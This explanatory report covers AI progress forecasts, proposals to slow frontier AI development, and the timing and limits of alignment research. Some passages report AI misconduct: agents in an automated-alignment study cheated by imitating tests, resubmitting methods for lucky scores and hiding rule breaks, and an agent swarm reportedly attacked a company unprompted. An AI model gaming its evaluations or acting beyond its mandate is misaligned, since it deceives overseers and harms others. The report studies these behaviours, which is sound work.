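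In 2026 Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) and 401 members of the public about AI progress up to 2030. The superforecasters expected slower progress than the AI specialists, according to *How fast is AI going to develop?*. Only the AI specialists typically expected economic growth above 4 per cent a year if AI progressed rapidly. Four per cent is far below the 20 per cent Nordhaus used to define an abrupt break, so most of these forecasters don't think an intelligence explosion would transform the economy by 2030.

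In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The advances they predicted in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

This is a reason to discount forecasts of very slow progress, but the evidence covers only one period, in which nearly everyone underestimated the pace. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will score well in any such period. Company leaders have better access to unreleased models than anyone else, but they also have a stronger reason to impress investors.

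Even specialists' forecasts can change quickly. The AI Futures Project publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress. In August 2026, its forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such AI would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given a 50 per cent chance of reaching this milestone before 2029.

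They were right to respond to new evidence, but most of it concerned one company, and METR's estimate was very uncertain. That same month Naam concluded from OpenAI's and Google's data that the AI Futures Project's forecasts were far too fast.

### A warning from inside and outside the companies

In September 2026, a group of 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They concluded that preliminary evidence suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. They expect AI to do most AI research within a few years and think it might do all of it.

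They cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for r, the return to research, in three areas of AI. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But they find the evidence on computing power mixed, and they know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

The paper shouldn't count as 22 independent judgements, because much of it rests on the same models and measurements as earlier work, and two of its authors, Eth and Davidson, produced some of that work. It is better evidence that senior people at competing companies take the possibility seriously enough to ask governments to prepare for it.

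Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research and to develop ways of controlling the pace, perhaps including a limit on how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. They want these tools ready in advance because an explosion would move faster than normal lawmaking. They also warn that a government could abuse the tools by slowing every company except a favoured one. Kahn (2026) reported that month, in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, that Pachocki himself hopes for a slowdown.

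### Calls to slow down

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, issued a more radical statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, whose stated fears ranged from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction. The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but no date, so it concerns the order of events more than their timing.

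*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It launched with 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, reasoning that no single company or country can do so alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

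Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. If that is accurate, an agreement to slow down would need penalties and not just inspections, because a company that knew its rival had slowed would still gain by racing. But if each company would willingly slow down as long as its rivals did, reliable inspections could be enough.

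Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

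Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He believes today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom similarly argues for a short pause once a capable system exists.

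The claim requires very fast progress in safety. If the risk is 20 per cent and safety work lowers it by 5 per cent a year, as in the earlier examples, two more years would reduce it only to about 18 per cent. To halve it in two years, researchers would have to cut it by nearly 30 per cent a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence, and thinks a slowdown would have to last many years.

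### Reasons for refusing

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Both responses treat AI as a contest between countries. Such a contest is a strong reason not to slow down alone, but a weak reason not to seek an agreement. Both responses also assume that the winner could control what it had built.

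Trump's administration accepts some delays. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The White House later agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents and promoted a voluntary safety accord among American companies.

Voluntary promises to hold back dangerous models may not be enough. A company that doesn't release a finished model can still use it for its own research, and OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards.

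Commercial interests could explain positions on either side. A company that is behind has an obvious reason to oppose limits, while one that is ahead might welcome them. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing. Warnings about a product's power can attract investors. Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity than essays, although a sincere belief can still be wrong.

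### How far have the pauses moved the date?

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, Landymore reports. Companies can choose to stop a training run, but delaying one run by six weeks doesn't delay advanced AI by six weeks, because research continues in the meantime.

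Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that delay and proposed a legal speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much later advanced AI would arrive:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
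| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for white-collar work |

These figures are very uncertain, and the last row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the model, the rule delays the automation of AI research by roughly one waiting period. If that held for longer waits, gaining the year or two that Amodei wants would require a waiting period of about the same length.

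In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach the level he fears. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 12 weeks.

Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every country joined, which would show how much of his objection depends on China. OpenAI's position is similar. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman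 argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how far superintelligence can exceed people.

Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. He thinks alignment needs many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary to make the risk very small.

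## The case for sustained work on alignment

If alignment needs many years of work, as Lifland thinks, people should start early and keep going. The four-step argument leads to similar advice. If the long-run outcome is still open and advanced AI could settle it abruptly, people have to do the alignment work beforehand. Since nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, they should do that work steadily.

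That conclusion needs more than the premises supply. The value of a piece of work is roughly

chance that the outcome is still open × chance that the work changes it × difference in value between the outcomes

The first step of the argument supports the first factor. The second step supports the third factor, because the difference between a good and a bad outcome is enormous if either would last for millions of years. Abruptness affects the second factor only by making work done before the transition more useful than corrections made afterwards. None of the steps shows that alignment research succeeds, however high the stakes.

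The middle factor is also the most uncertain. Tarsney's two estimates of how much a million dollars could improve humanity's prospects differ by a factor of 5,000, while estimates of 30 and 90 per cent for the chance that the outcome is open differ by only a factor of three.

The formula should count only changes that wouldn't have happened anyway. If a company would have found the same method a month later, the work only brings it forward by a month. The result can also be negative, since a reliable alignment method could help a tyrant or persuade a worried government to launch sooner. Even if alignment research as a whole is extremely valuable, one more year of it may add little, so it matters when people do the work.

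### Working early and working late

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives one reason for working late and four for working early. The reason for working late is that people can foresee the near future better than the distant future. A researcher might spend ten years on one way of making self-improving AI safe, then learn that the danger lay elsewhere or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Someone who starts later knows more about what is needed.

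Some work is worth more if it comes early:

- Changing the direction of a field helps more before people have spent years going the wrong way.
- Training and better organisation pay off for longer.
- Recruitment can grow like an investment. Ord thought an early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of later work, until most of the people likely to join had done so.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, which was Yudkowsky's main concern. Ord was least sure about this one, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

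He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Surveys at the time gave median dates of 2040 to 2050 for human-level AI. He therefore recommended building up people, money and influence first and doing most of the technical work later, except for early research that would show whether the danger was real or make the subject respectable enough to attract others.

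The same reasoning leads to different advice now that advanced AI may be only a few years away. Researchers can study systems much closer to the ones that will matter, and a student who needs six years of training may finish too late. But the date is still very uncertain. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80 per cent range of three to 100 years away. He put the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, so on his figures the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of its expected value.

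METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic came out eight months later. Someone who now gives even odds of such AI within five years should halve their estimate of the book's value. That is a large reduction, but Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. Some slow projects would therefore still be worthwhile.

### Preparing for an early date and a late one

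Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive is another reason to do technical work now. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) points out that only people working today can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many others will have a chance to prepare for AI that arrives late. He assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. The value of one extra unit of work is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the total amount of work people will do.

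Suppose advanced AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 5 years and an 80 per cent chance of arriving in 30. People will have done 100 researcher-years of alignment work suited to the early date by the time it comes, and 1,000 suited to the late one. An extra researcher-year is then worth 0.2/100, or 0.002, if aimed at the early date, and 0.8/1,000, or 0.0008, if aimed at the late one. The extra year is worth two and a half times as much when spent preparing for the early date, even though that date is only a quarter as likely.

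| Chance of the early date | Value of an extra year of work on it, compared with the late date |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 times |
| 9% | Equal |
| 20% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 10 times |

A funder with enough money for 300 extra researcher-years shouldn't spend all of it on the early date, because the advantage of funding work for that date shrinks as the work accumulates. If the early date has a 20 per cent chance, the best division is 180 researcher-years for the early date and 120 for the late one. This brings the totals to 280 and 1,120, in the same proportion as the probabilities.

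Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers put AI within 20 years at 0.22 times as likely as AI in the following 50 years, current work at 1.5 times as relevant to the earlier case, and total work on the later case at ten times as much. Multiplying these figures makes work on the earlier case about three times as valuable as work on the later one. But the lowest answers combined give a ratio of about an eighth, and the highest give about 150. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, preparing for the later case is about one and a half times as valuable as preparing for the earlier one. The models give stronger support for doing some work on both cases than for prioritizing either one.

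They also depend on the assumption about doublings. If aligning advanced AI takes at least 500 researcher-years, a field that can complete only 100 before the early date will fail even with one more year of research. Anyone who thinks alignment is that hard should respond to the prospect of an early arrival mainly by trying to delay it.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that experienced researchers who want to prevent an AI takeover concentrate on early arrival dates for advanced AI, because they can start work at once. It suggests that funders think more about dates around 2035, because it takes time to find people and projects that can use large sums well.

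### Should funders save their money?

In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, a 2020 working paper, MacAskill doubted that resources spent now can do more good than the same resources at almost any other time. If civilisation survives, an enormous number of people will live after us, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were among the most influential people ever to live. Knowledge has also been growing. Someone in 1600 would have had little idea how to help the far future, and people in 2300 may think the same about us.

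The coincidence is less remarkable if the future can be settled only once. Suppose humanity could last 10,000 centuries, and each century has a 1 per cent chance of settling the outcome if no earlier one has. This century's chance is then 1 per cent, far more than one in 10,000. In 2025 MacAskill himself estimated that this century would remove about a third of the variance in the future's value. If so, at most two other centuries could remove as much.

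His point about knowledge is harder to answer. A century can be decisive even if no one alive then knows how to improve the outcome. This is Ord's concern about nearsightedness on a much larger scale.

The economist Philip Trammell has developed a financial argument for waiting. Most donors and governments are impatient, so they spend more on the present than someone who cares equally about all generations would. A patient donor can leave current needs to them, invest, and spend a larger sum later. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, a fund grows about 130-fold in a century.

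Saving money to spend later works much less well if money is useless for alignment after advanced AI arrives. Over five years, the same fund grows by 28 per cent. With Ord's one-in-five chance that advanced AI arrives in that time, the fund's expected value for alignment rises by only about 2 per cent. If the chance is one in two, it falls by 36 per cent. Money spent now can also pay to train people who then train others, which may bring a better return than 5 per cent a year.

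*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, models when funders should spend their money and concludes that they should probably be spending more now. It named the FTX Foundation as one of the field's important funders. The cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt in November 2022, which showed that saved money can disappear before anyone spends it.

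A short wait could still be very worthwhile if it let donors fund research done by AI instead of by humans. In *How to Make the Future Better*, discussed below, MacAskill suggests that large donors could pay for AI to do strategy research just before AGI arrives.

### Leaving the research to AI

Much of today's alignment research may be redundant if AI systems will soon do such research cheaply, on models much like the ones whose alignment matters. Bostrom and Amodei both expect rapid safety progress once researchers have very capable systems to study.

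Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a limited version of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a way to train it out of a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, wrote it up and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores and code before trying again.

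The score combined three to five tests of the same behaviour using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve results on every test to score above zero. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one safety test secret from the agents.

For each of the ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also improved results on the secret test. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke it. Giving agents several tests to improve on seems to have been important, because agents with only one found methods that didn't generalise.

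For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods, for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. The agents cost about $4 an hour in AI model usage, and the researchers were paid $150.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people got one attempt without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human method that preserved the model's other abilities scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can search through many training methods cheaply, but weaker evidence that they have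 better ideas than people.

The agents also cheated sometimes. Chen and colleagues detected and excluded cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the tests or hid that they had broken a rule. The program that approved the agents' code was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some of the same things as the agents.

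The largest gap is that Chen and colleagues deliberately chose only problems that came with a test. They cite Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026). *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that the important parts of alignment research are hard to check. Nobody can safely give a dangerous system real power to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, then judge what the results imply. If AI learns this work from people's approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

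Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if the AI researchers aren't trying to deceive anyone. They are especially concerned about combining evidence. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. But if all ten assume that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and that assumption has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 per cent. Copies of one AI may share many assumptions like this, and more studies by the same AI wouldn't remove them.

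In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because people may discover the mistake only after deploying a misaligned system. Human researchers face the same problem, so it isn't a reason to refuse help from AI, but it means that success on Chen and colleagues' ten problems can't show whether AI will be reliable where no test exists.

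These results affect which work is worth doing now. A researcher who spends a year on one more method for reducing flattery will probably be overtaken by agents that can try a hundred in a week. Designing good tests for problems that lack them seems likely to stay useful much longer. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests while agents search for methods. METR found that none of the evaluations recent models designed were useful, which suggests that AI is still weak at designing tests. People also need to learn how to check AI research before they rely on it.

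Leaving most of the work until late also requires having enough time left to do it. If software improves a thousandfold within six months of full automation, as in the accelerating example, alignment researchers will have to use their new assistants very quickly, or somebody will have to slow the improvement down.

### Problems that alignment doesn't solve

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, argues that the future doesn't depend on alignment alone. Many people who expect superintelligence think it does, because humanity would permanently lose control if alignment failed, and aligned AI could solve the remaining problems if it succeeded. But an AI that faithfully obeys its owners could help them seize a country or make a hasty moral view permanent. The premises about openness and lock-in apply to these dangers as much as to misalignment.

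Forethought's note on timelines shows how much could depend on when advanced AI arrives. Its two authors estimated the chance of a nearly ideal future if AI doesn't take over, allowing for concentrated power, other catastrophes, bad values and failures of moral reflection.

| AI research fully automated by | First author's estimate | Second author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 21% | 4.4% |
| 2035 | 27% | 6.8% |
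| 2045 | 14% | 4.3% |

(The first author's published inputs for 2045 actually multiply to about 16 per cent.) On these figures, preventing every AI takeover would still leave at least a 73 per cent chance of missing a nearly ideal future. The authors describe many of the inputs as guesses and say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. They also assume that nearly ideal futures contain almost all the possible value. Someone who thinks a decent future is half as good as an ideal one would think much less is at stake in these other problems.

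The note separates the value of preventing a takeover from the value of improving the future if there isn't one. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80 per cent and the chance of a nearly ideal future without one is 27 per cent, the first author's figure. Raising the first chance by one percentage point adds 0.27 points to the overall chance of a nearly ideal future, while raising the second by one point adds 0.8. A one-point improvement in how people use aligned AI is then worth about three times as much as a one-point cut in takeover risk, though the calculation doesn't show which is easier to achieve.

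MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that later AI can handle some problems. They think people should prepare now for problems that arrive before superintelligence can help, and for those where the chance to act will have passed by then.

| Problem | Leave it to later AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new drugs | Mostly | AI may soon search far faster than people |
| Nanotechnology, and technology for changing people's preferences | Mostly | It will probably come late, though a few people should become experts now |
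| AI-assisted seizures of power | No | They could happen before superintelligence exists, and the winners would then control it |
| Rules for claiming resources in space | No | Treaties take years, and early precedents can last for decades |
| Agreements between rivals to share power | No | The winner will have no reason to agree afterwards |
| Officials who can understand and use AI advice | No | Training people and changing procurement rules takes years |

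The agreement between rivals depends on neither knowing who will win. Suppose a country has a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything and otherwise gets nothing. It might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources, because the first fifth would meet its most important needs. If it then won, it would have to give up four fifths to keep the agreement, so both sides need a way to bind themselves before either wins.

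Human institutions are slow even when everyone wants them to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the century of technological progress after 1925 happens in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Better AI advisers could help, but presidents would still need time to sleep and legislatures time to meet.

MacAskill lists possible measures in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). To prevent autocracy, developers could make AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and test them for secret loyalties. Armies could also get their AI from more than one company. New space treaties could require international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system.

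He also suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with temporary agreements, started to renegotiate them after five years and replaced them four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

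An expiry date for a temporary institution that controls superintelligence is useful only if the people running the institution respect it. As with the long reflection, they might refuse to give up control, so the institution would need members strong enough to end it.

He suggests that a leading country could slow the intelligence explosion by keeping people involved in AI research and not combining different companies' computers for one enormous training run. Rivals would be tempted to race ahead, but they would probably discover each other's violations and could respond by speeding up again. This makes cooperation easier than in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

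Some of these measures conflict. A country far ahead of the others could slow down without losing its lead, but it could also dominate everyone else. MacAskill therefore prefers a coalition of democracies, a global project, or a leading country in which power is widely shared. He calls the proposals potential actions, not thoroughly examined plans, and expects many to be misguided or even harmful.

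Several of them also require alignment. For example, an AI can refuse to take part in a coup only if its developers know how to make it refuse reliably. The objection therefore gives good reason to spread effort more widely, but only weak reason to abandon alignment research.

### What if the danger never ends?

Preventing a catastrophe this century is worth less if another is likely to happen in the next. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses this point against people who combine high estimates of existential risk with the claim that reducing it now is overwhelmingly important. He extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In its simplest form, every century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of ending everything. The expected value of the future is

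v × (1 − r) / r

If people cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, the chance of survival rises by f × r. Surviving gives humanity an expected 1/r centuries, counting this one. If each century is worth v, the gain is f × r × v / r, or f × v. The gain doesn't depend on r because a higher risk gives people more to remove but also shortens the expected future. Removing all of this century's risk would therefore be worth only as much as one century.

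The usual reply is that the danger won't last, because lock-in could end it. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and alignment work cuts it to 18 per cent. The table shows the value of that reduction if the risk is 20 per cent per century for some number of later centuries, then falls permanently to 0.1 per cent.

| Further centuries at 20% risk | Value of the cut, in centuries like this one |
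|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 4 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 0.4 |
| The danger never ends | 0.1 |

The work has its largest value only if the danger ends soon. If advanced AI brings a lasting, secure order this century, the same two-point cut in risk is worth 200 times as much as it would be if the danger continued forever. This reply is coherent, but it makes the argument rely on lock-in to explain both why the outcome matters for so long and why humanity survives to enjoy it. It also requires the right kind of lock-in, because a permanent order with terrible values might be very safe from extinction but would not be worth prolonging.

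Alignment work could also lower the risk in later centuries if people keep using its methods. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to effects that last for different lengths of time. In the example, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 per cent in every century is worth about 0.56 centuries, more than five times as much as cutting it only in this century.

Thorstad's result means that the value of reducing the risk is no longer astronomical, but it isn't small. Even if the danger never ends, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 per cent in this century alone is worth a tenth of a century, or ten years of life for the whole world.
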